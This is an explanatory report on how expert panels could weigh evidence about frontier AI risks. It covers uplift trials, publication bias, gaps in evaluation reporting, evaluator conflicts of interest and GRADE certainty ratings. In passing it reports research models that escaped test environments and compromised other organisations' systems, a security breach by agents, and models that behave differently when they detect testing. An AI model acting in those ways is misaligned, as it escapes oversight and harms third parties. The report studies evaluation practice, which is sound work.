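| Intervention | Regular mammograms | Which system, with which tools and safeguards | Leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off, plus the internet |
| Method | Randomised trials | How evaluators test it, and with how much elicitation | Randomised trial over eight weeks, after four hours of training in using the models |
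| Comparison | No routine mammograms | The internet, an older model or a rival's model | The internet alone |
| Outcome | Deaths from breast cancer | A measurable step towards a named harm | Completing a set of laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus |

Written out, the question becomes: "Are people with little laboratory experience more likely to complete these tasks within eight weeks if they have mid-2025 models without safety classifiers as well as the internet, rather than the internet alone?" (Safety classifiers are filters that detect and block dangerous requests.)

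*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no protocols and no human help. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Because so few people finished, the result is very imprecise. At one end of the confidence interval, models cut the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without them, and at the other they multiply it by more than two and a half.

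Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured a different outcome and got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave novices problems to solve on a computer, including written questions and coding tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, though the studies also differed in their participants and in how long the tasks took. A panel that asked only about "uplift" could reach opposite conclusions depending on which study it cited.

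The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of outcome. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with the company's Beam model and others with Kimi K3. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether releasing Beam would add to existing risk. It can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet, and if both models were very dangerous, the trial would show little difference between them. Reflection also acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

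### Finding all the evidence

Once the question is fixed, the reviewers begin the systematic review by writing down where they will search and which studies they will include. Usually two people then screen the studies and extract the results independently, so that one person's preferences have less influence. The reviewers judge how far each study's flaws could have distorted its result before they summarise the evidence as a whole.

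AI researchers can follow these steps. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) preregistered a review of advice on how to evaluate AI systems, found 748 candidate papers and kept the 52 that met their criteria. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and agreed closely on how to classify them. But a panel would more often need a review of results, which are harder to find than recommendations.

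Even a perfect search finds only what somebody has made available. If twenty teams test a useless drug, about one will get a statistically significant result by chance, and if only that result reaches a journal, a reviewer will conclude that the drug has an effect. This problem, called publication bias, has badly affected medicine, partly because companies had money at stake. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. GRADE lets a panel lower its certainty when it suspects publication bias, but the panel needs some way of knowing that results are missing.

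In AI, the bias can make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are. A developer wants high scores on tests of useful ability and low scores on tests of danger, and sometimes these are nearly the same test. Academics may have an incentive to report danger, because a paper showing that a model is dangerous may attract more attention than one showing that it is not. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the published evidence is too reassuring.

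Several features of the field make a review harder still, the most serious being that companies hold many of the results. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, cites recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that nobody outside could have discovered or verified it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), goes further and says that safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 themselves, but the claim fairly describes most evidence about unreleased models.

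Companies also choose which of their results to publish. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, list ways to make a system look better than it is: reporting only the benchmarks it does well on, testing it on its training data, or comparing it with rivals only where it wins. They find that recent model reports from some of the largest developers include very little about why the company chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others. McCaslin and colleagues add that a company might publish only the scores of a model with its safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

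Much of the remaining evidence is in preprints, leaderboards and company blogs. A search of journals would miss it, and a preprint can change after a reviewer has read it. Preprints can also contain inconsistencies that a journal's editors might have caught. For example, the abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the main text gives 101,955 and 12. The discrepancy does not affect the findings, but a reviewer has to record which version and which figure they used.

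Finally, the AI models under study keep changing. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial, but a company can withdraw a model before anyone has repeated a study of it. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 while Zhang and colleagues were collecting data for the other study, and they added it to the models that participants could use. A team repeating either study may have to use newer models, and if it gets a different result, it won't know whether the first study was wrong or the models had improved.

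### What public reports leave out

Reuel and colleagues have made the largest count of these gaps. In June 2026 they applied their Evaluation Cards, a standard record for evaluation results, to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. They checked whether each result included the basic settings another team would need to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For agent tests, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run were always missing.

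In 180 cases where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. The typical benchmark had 10.7 per cent of its documentation fields filled in.

The most worrying figure for a systematic review is that 98.2 per cent of the pairings of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so a reviewer usually has nothing to check a score against. Where different organisations had scored the same thing in the same way, 94 of 181 comparisons (51.9 per cent) differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold that Reuel and colleagues set. This threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some differences may be noise. Results that only the developer had reported were much rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8 per cent) than for agent benchmarks (15.1 per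 cent), which is mildly encouraging.

These numbers cover what reached a few shared databases, partly through automated copying from leaderboards. Some of the missing settings may be in the original papers. The database also contained no links to preregistered plans, and it is unclear whether evaluators write no such plans or the sources have no place to record them. Either way, a reviewer would have to look for the information one result at a time.

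Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked instead at who did an evaluation, with what access, and under what terms. They read 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine features. The reports did reasonably well on what the evaluators tested (1.25 on average) and very badly on the integrity of the process (0.15). Only three disclosed how the company or evaluator chose the people involved, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly described the volunteers who provided human scores for comparison. Seven stated what access and resources the evaluators had. None gave a point at which its findings would expire, such as further training of the model.

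The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report with no outside review would get full marks for review if it disclosed and justified this. Staufer and colleagues also found little pressure to do better. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only two for disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources. The sample is old for this field, and practice may have improved since.

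### Proposed remedies

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report should explain which threat the test relates to, show a sample question, describe the grading and the elicitation, give the uncertainty in the score, and compare the score with a human baseline or explain why there is none. It should also say in advance what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. If a detail is too dangerous to print, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation.

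Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, which companies had written before the standard existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and none met the other seven. No report gave full details of elicitation or said concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest. This comparison is far more useful for judging risk than knowing that Gemini beat its predecessor.

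STREAM covers one type of test in one field, and a badly designed benchmark can get a perfect score on it. Other groups offer similar advice for studies that STREAM leaves out. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes practices for human uplift studies, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* asks reports to state participants' expertise in biology and experience with the model. The Forum, the developers' industry body, also wants reports to include one example question, so it accepts at least that part of STREAM.

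A checklist improves the reports that companies publish but does nothing about the results they never publish, which preregistration is meant to help with. Under Carro and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators settle their goals, methods and analysis, file the plan in a repository that records the date, and only then collect and analyse the data. They can still change the plan, which matters because pilot runs often reveal problems, but the final report must explain every change.

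Hong and colleagues' trial shows the benefit of registering a plan. They registered completion of the core tasks as their main outcome, and the models made no significant difference to it. They also estimate that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they registered their plan, readers can see that this more eye-catching figure came from an analysis added afterwards, and can give it less weight.

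Clinical trial registers work largely because researchers have to use them. As Carro and colleagues note, most jurisdictions require researchers to register their methods and analysis plans before a clinical trial. PREP-Eval is voluntary, so a company that expects an awkward result can choose not to register the test. A compulsory register would probably do more for systematic reviews than any reporting checklist, because reviewers could count the evaluations that were started but never published. It would have to allow confidential entries, since even the titles of some tests could reveal an unreleased product or a dangerous method.

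The International Network's Canadian member has published a shorter list for evaluators of all kinds, in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (the initials are those of the Network's current name). At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to;
- what they measured and how;
- the exact model or system and its settings;
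- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any potential conflicts of interest.

The list is less detailed than STREAM but applies far more widely. It is also more specific about what to withhold: dangerous test questions, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test set that developers can't train on it. Evaluators would share different amounts with the public, with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and with the developer. This is sensible, but if a consensus panel relies on material that only trusted bodies may see, its readers can't check the reasoning. The panel would at least have to say which conclusions depend on confidential evidence.

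### Access is not yet evidence

In September 2026, several leading companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside them. This could give reviewers many of the results they can't get now. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not enough and raises the question of how to make sure the results are useful.

If an evaluator spends three months at a company, reads internal logs, talks to staff and comes away reassured, a panel can't do much with that impression. It needs to know which question the evaluator asked, which records they saw, what they tested and what would have changed their mind. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any evaluation what it actually measured and what claims that supports, and a general impression of a company doesn't establish either.

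Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Even an evaluator with excellent access may therefore find nothing definite to check.

Access still matters. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, because a model that can tell it is being tested ("evaluation awareness") may behave differently in the test. The AI Evaluator Forum letter sets out some of the conditions under which such access would produce evidence. Evaluators would publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and companies would bring in several evaluating organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. A consensus body could also write its question in the five-part form before the evaluators start,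 so that a reviewer can compare results from teams at different companies.

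## Choosing the panel and handling conflicts of interest

Once organisers have a question and the evidence on it, they need a panel to judge that evidence. Most people with first-hand knowledge of AI evaluation work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on one for access to its models. Each of these is a possible conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or intellectual stake that could bias a panel member's judgement. A member with a conflict may still be honest and right, but readers can't tell whether the conflict has biased the member's judgement, and often the member can't either.

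### Kinds of conflict and what to do about them

The most obvious conflicts of interest are financial, such as a salary, shares, consulting fees or a research grant from a company that the panel's advice could affect. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* identified conflicts for 135 of the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines. Among those with conflicts, 61 per cent had been consultants, advisers or employees, and only 7 per cent held shares. Shares probably matter much more in AI, because developers pay many of their staff partly in equity, which they can keep after they leave.

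Career interests are less visible. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it now. A family member's financial interests can matter as much as the panelist's own, since partners often share finances. A panelist's employer can also have a stake. For example, an organization that evaluates AI systems stands to gain if the panel advises developers to hire outside evaluators.

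The hardest conflict of interest to manage is attachment to one's own published view. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a report warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory will probably resist evidence that their whole field has found nothing. The AI equivalent might be a researcher who built a popular benchmark, or one who has argued for years that models will (or won't) escape human control.

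The mildest way for organisers to handle a member's conflict of interest is to disclose it, which warns readers but leaves the member's influence intact. Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

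A stricter response is to let members with a conflict discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. They can still persuade the others, especially if they write the first draft, so some bodies also bar them from drafting. The most severe response is to keep them off the panel. Some bodies require members to sell their shares, which removes that conflict but not conflicts that come from friendships or reputation.

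### What medical bodies require

The Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards were less strict than NIH's rule for its conferences. Under the standards, candidates must declare their current and planned interests, including intellectual and institutional ones, before the organisers choose the panel. Members must explain to the rest of the panel how these interests could influence their work. They must also sell any investments, their own or their family's, that the recommendations could affect, and stay off the advisory boards of affected companies. The chair should have no conflicts, and conflicted members may vote but should make up only a minority of the panel.

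The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of organisations that produce medical guidelines, published nine principles in 2015 that are stricter about voting. Nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. Experts with conflicts may join the discussion of particular topics, provided the organisers invite a balance of opinions. Members should update their declarations of interest at every meeting, and an oversight committee, rather than the panel, should set and apply the rules.

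The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology limit the number of panellists with conflicts and require recusal. In their guidelines of the early 2010s, they counted ties from the 12 months before work began and wanted the chair and at least half the committee to have no relevant ties. Other members could not draft or vote on text that their ties affected. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the two bodies' 2025 procedures also cover ties to competitors. A panellist paid by the maker of a rival drug may discuss the recommendation but not vote on it, because that company would profit if the panel rejected the drug under review.

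The 12-month period is short by the standards of scientific journals. PNAS, for example, asks authors about the previous 48 months. A longer period captures more real ties, but also includes people whose last contact with a company was one paid lecture three years ago.

Medical bodies often break their own conflict-of-interest rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* compared organisations' stated policies with the disclosures in their guidelines. Of 41 organisations that said most committee members must be free of conflicts, 25 had produced a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to biomedical companies. In the Danish study, only one of the 45 guidelines had a conflict-of-interest statement, although 43 had at least one author with a conflict. An AI body that adopts a good policy should therefore also appoint someone to check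 that organisers follow it.

### Do conflicts change recommendations?

Researchers long knew more about how common conflicts of interest were than about their effects. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, searched three decades of literature and found only 12 relevant studies, nine of them from the United States. They summarised the results in words rather than pooling them into a single estimate.

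In a 2020 systematic review in the BMJ, Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled results on whether documents favoured a drug or device more often when their authors had financial ties to drug or device companies. In four studies of 86 guidelines, the relative risk was 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.69. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 guidelines without such ties favoured a drug, about 63 of every 100 with ties would do so, but the interval includes no effect. When the reviewers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the estimate was again 1.26 and the interval narrowed to between 1.09 and 1.44.

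This is reasonable evidence that financial ties and favourable advice go together, but weaker evidence that the ties cause the advice, because a company may hire experts who already like its drug. The distinction matters less when choosing a panel, since a panel full of the company's consultants will lean towards the drug either way.

The same review included one study of professional interests, which found that guidelines with a radiologist among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). The study covered only 12 guidelines, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the 1997 mammography panel, where a radiologist co-wrote the minority report in favour of screening. It also suggests how evaluators might vote on whether developers should buy more evaluations. Experience often pushes people in the same direction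 as self-interest. Radiologists may also favour screening because they see the cancers it finds, and evaluators may favour testing because they see the problems it finds.

No comparable research exists on whether AI evaluators with ties to developers reach more favourable results. A first study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could group evaluations of the same model on the same test by the evaluators' ties, then compare the scores and the conclusions drawn from them. Reuel and colleagues documented a shortage of results from more than one party, which would limit the number of possible comparisons.

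### A guideline that a second panel upheld

In 2006, the Infectious Diseases Society of America published a Lyme disease guideline that advised against long courses of antibiotics for people whose symptoms persist after standard treatment. Some patients and doctors strongly disagreed, and insurers could cite the guideline when they refused to pay for such treatment. Connecticut's attorney general opened an antitrust investigation and said in 2008 that the society had not checked panellists for conflicts of interest before appointing them. He also said that several panellists had undisclosed interests in drug companies, diagnostic tests, patents or consulting for insurers, and that the panel had shut out opposing views.

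The society denied wrongdoing but agreed to have a new panel review the guideline and an independent medical ethicist screen the panel's members for conflicts. The new panel held a public hearing, and in 2010 it upheld all 69 recommendations.

The society's poor handling of the conflicts took up several years, led to a legal settlement, and gave opponents a reason to dismiss advice that a second panel found sound. The conflicts themselves can be read as harmless. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* disagrees and treats the affair as a warning about how societies write guidelines. Its authors were active in organisations that opposed the guideline, which is itself an intellectual conflict of interest.

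### If the experts can't vote

The main argument against strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. A cardiologist who has run the big trials of a drug has usually taken money from its maker to fund them. A panel without such people can misread a study or recommend something that no hospital can do.

Medicine usually handles conflicts of interest by having experts explain the studies and answer questions, while people without conflicts vote. NIH's conferences did this, and their record shows that it works only if the voters understand enough to challenge what they hear. The cross-examination that Jacoby wanted would help them do that.

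AI has fewer experts than medicine. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes third-party assessment as "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work. Its members have an interest in saying so, because a shortage of outside assessors is a good reason to rely on internal tests, but the description is still plausible. A conflict-of-interest rule that medicine could apply with little loss might therefore leave an AI panel without anyone who has run the test under discussion.

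### AEF-1 and the open letter

The most detailed independence rules in AI are in AEF-1, a standard for evaluators rather than consensus panels. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published it in 2025. It includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each evaluation.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the part of AEF-1 on what evaluators need to do their work. Evaluators should at least be able to send the model any query they like, and ideally see its internal workings. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

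The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including any equity the developer's competitors hold in them. The checklist covers whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that AEF-1 also addresses recusal and pay that depends on the result.

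Evaluators helped write these rules for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff contributed to (*november 2025 progress report*, 2025), and it was one of the first to use the standard. Medical societies also write their own conflict policies, but GIN's principles call for an oversight committee to apply the rules, whereas an evaluator completes the AEF-1 checklist itself.

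The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further on money. Under its proposals, developers should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, or have other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. The Forum also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to a company's board. The company could redact findings only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. The signatories include the heads of several evaluators that would receive this work, though they signed in a personal capacity.

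### How Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in

Evaluators had practical reasons to want this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch problems that arise during development, when a company may already be using the model internally. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't check those procedures.

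In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* sets out the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

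Both sets of terms leave the evaluator in charge of its conclusions, which is the letter's central demand. Anthropic's terms match that demand more closely, at least for METR. An agreed scope could become a problem if evaluators find something worrying outside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that overly restrictive terms could stop evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings, and that developers' control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine a review's independence or credibility.

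Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison helps in picturing the daily work, but a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't end the visit, whereas METR is there by invitation. METR's access has improved with each invitation. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. An evaluator in this position has to keep asking for things it needs that the company may refuse.

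### Criticism of the evaluators' independence

Bak-Coleman published two critiques within a week. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors paid for the organisations that inspect oil companies. He applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

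People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and his second article is about its gaps.

The AEF-1 checklist asks only about simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer "no". Bak-Coleman describes two real cases. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

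AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

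**Family, donors and future access.** Bak-Coleman also finds AEF-1 too lenient on conflicts involving relatives, friends and colleagues. He says it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't address evaluators' hope of future access. In an invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation organization with money from their father, who also invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better-paid job there. He worries that he would lose both the job and any later invitation to evaluate the company if his report were unfavorable. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

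The objection about jobs is the strongest and the easiest to address. The Forum could add two questions, one about jobs in the past few years and one about job offers and negotiations. AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, but this general duty leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant. METR did disclose the job talks in its report on Anthropic, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them, but the Danish guidelines show how little some authors disclose when nobody asks.

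*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Its authors included staff of the evaluators METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. The paper appeared ten months before Bak-Coleman's articles, so the disagreement is partly about how quickly evaluators should bind themselves to rules that some of them already support.

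Ties to competitors are harder to handle. A heart drug may have three or four rivals, but general-purpose models all compete with one another. If AI bodies copied the cardiologists' rule, a tie to any leading developer would count as a conflict in an evaluation of every other one. That may be correct in principle, since a rival's shareholder gains from a damaging report, but it would disqualify many of the experts in a small field.

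Donors' stakes are a concern, but it is unclear which way they would bias reports. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. A donor whose wealth rises with those companies' value might prefer reassuring reports. But the same donors often give because they think AI is very dangerous, so they might prefer alarming ones. Disclosure at least lets readers consider both possibilities. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank" claims.

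Disclosure forms cannot remove a panelist's hope of future access to developers' models. METR says that developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Adan and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in 12 African evaluation projects. Projects that designed their own evaluations but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the researchers worked from documents, but the mechanism is plausible. Laws that guarantee access, or contracts that run for several years whatever the findings, would reduce this dependence more than disclosure does.

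Adan and colleagues also looked at the joint tests run by the International Network's members. Singapore and the UK led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenyan researchers designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Organisers who invite members from many countries to a consensus panel should bear in mind that someone who has helped to write tests but never had the means to run them may find it hard to contest the judgement of people who have run them.

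### A panel of twelve

Suppose a panel has to decide whether a developer should have to commission a human uplift study from an outside evaluator before releasing a new model, if automated tests can't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows how twelve invented members would be sorted under the Institute of Medicine's rule and GIN's if the organisers look back 12 months and count household income.

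| Member | Tie | Conflict under the Institute of Medicine's rule? | Vote under GIN's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist (chair) | None | No | Yes |
| Statistician | None | No | Yes |
| Laboratory biosafety officer | None | No | Yes |
| Consumer-rights lawyer | None | No | Yes |
| Machine learning professor | Developer's grant, ended two years ago | No | Yes |
| Benchmark designer | Has argued in print that uplift studies waste money | Yes, intellectual | Yes, though GIN would rather avoid it |
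| Researcher at a nonprofit evaluator | Employer relies on free model access; main donor owns developer shares | Yes, institutional | Yes, though GIN would rather avoid it |
| Government scientist who runs uplift studies | In talks about a job at a developer | Yes, planned | No |
| Manager at a commercial evaluator | Employer sells uplift studies | Yes, financial | No |
| Developer's head of biosecurity | Salary and shares | Yes, financial | No |
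| Former developer employee who built its biology tests | Left eight months ago and sold the shares | Yes, recent | No |
| Policy researcher | Spouse works for a developer and owns shares | Yes, family | No |

Seven of the twelve members have conflicts of interest under the Institute of Medicine's rule, which allows only a minority of a panel to have them. The organisers would have to replace at least two of the seven, most obviously the developer's head of biosecurity and the commercial evaluator's manager. The policy researcher's spouse would have to sell the shares. All twelve members of the new panel could then vote, including the government scientist and the former employee, who have both done this kind of testing. But the panel would lose its two best sources on what such studies cost and how companies use the results.

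Under GIN's rule, all twelve original members can attend, but only seven can vote. Only one of the seven, the nonprofit evaluator's researcher, works for an organisation that tests models for danger, so the others would rely heavily on that person. In 1990, the Institute of Medicine warned NIH against this kind of reliance on one member. The benchmark designer, who has the strongest published opinion on the question, keeps a vote because they have no financial conflict. If the panel applied PNAS's 48-month period, the machine learning professor would lose their vote, leaving six voters.

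The organisers have a good alternative for this question, because many people in medicine and psychology have run randomised trials like these without ever working for an AI company. Two or three of them could take voting seats, while the five members with financial ties give evidence in public and answer questions from the panel and from each other.

Finding panellists without conflicts would be harder for a question about elicitation, because the people who know how to get the most out of a model mostly work for developers and evaluators. The Institute of Medicine's rule is probably the better choice for such a question. The organisers could let a minority with declared conflicts vote, keep them out of writing the first draft, and publish the result both with and without their votes.

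## Grading the certainty of evidence with GRADE

After gathering evidence, a panel must decide how far to trust each finding. Medical bodies used to do this mainly by ranking types of study, as on the scale the Institute of Medicine suggested to NIH in 1990. Such a ranking is easy to apply but can mislead. The cholestyramine trial behind NIH's 1984 advice on cholesterol would have ranked near the top because it was randomised, even though it provided very little evidence about what small children should eat. A single trial can also be good evidence about one outcome and poor evidence about another. Knowing which patients got the drug will hardly affect how doctors count deaths, but it could easily affect how they score pain.

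Reviewers who use GRADE consider all the studies on a question together and rate each outcome separately. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* traces the system to 2000, when an informal group set out to fix the shortcomings of existing grading systems and reduce the confusion caused by having so many. More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now use or endorse GRADE.

The reviewers start by choosing outcomes. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's medical research council, suggests that panels score each outcome from 1 to 9 for its importance to the decision. Only the critical ones, which score 7 or more, determine the overall rating behind a recommendation. Each outcome then ends up at one of four levels:

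| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

### Starting high or low, then rating down

GRADE initially rates evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and evidence from observational studies as low certainty. Observational studies compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't, and these groups may differ in ways that affect their health. Statistical adjustment can't reliably account for all of those differences.

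Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem. The standard account, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), tells reviewers to take off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. It is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. The total reduction is usually no more than three levels, and the rating cannot fall below "very low".

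Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting doctors see which treatment the next patient would get, or losing track of many patients. In Schünemann and colleagues' example of surgery for a slipped disc, the only trial in the analysis did not properly conceal the allocation, and the surgeons themselves rated how patients were doing, without blinding and on a crude scale. They consider this serious enough to lower the certainty of the evidence by two levels.

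Inconsistency means that studies give widely different results and nobody can explain why. If the difference has a good explanation, reviewers should split the question instead of lowering the rating. For example, surgery to clear a neck artery helps people with symptoms and severe narrowing but appears to harm people with no symptoms and slight narrowing, so the two groups need separate tables.

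Evidence can be indirect in any of the four parts of a medical question: population, intervention, comparison or outcome. If highly trained specialists performed an operation in every trial, the results may not hold in an ordinary hospital. If some trials compare drug A with a placebo and others compare drug B with a placebo, they provide only indirect evidence about whether A is better than B.

Studies with few participants or few events have wide confidence intervals. Reviewers may rate the evidence down for imprecision when the interval includes both no effect and an important benefit or harm. They also compare the total number of participants with the number a single trial would need to answer the question properly.

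The last problem is publication bias. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. Reviewers can rarely check a regulator's files, so they look for warning signs, such as a set of small studies all funded by industry. Because reviewers are often guessing, Guyatt and colleagues suggest calling the bias either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and rating down only for the second.

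### Rating up

Reviewers can also raise the certainty rating of observational evidence for three reasons, most commonly a large effect. They may add one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk fivefold. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (interval 2.98 to 6.68). Guyatt and colleagues would add one level because other differences between the families are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

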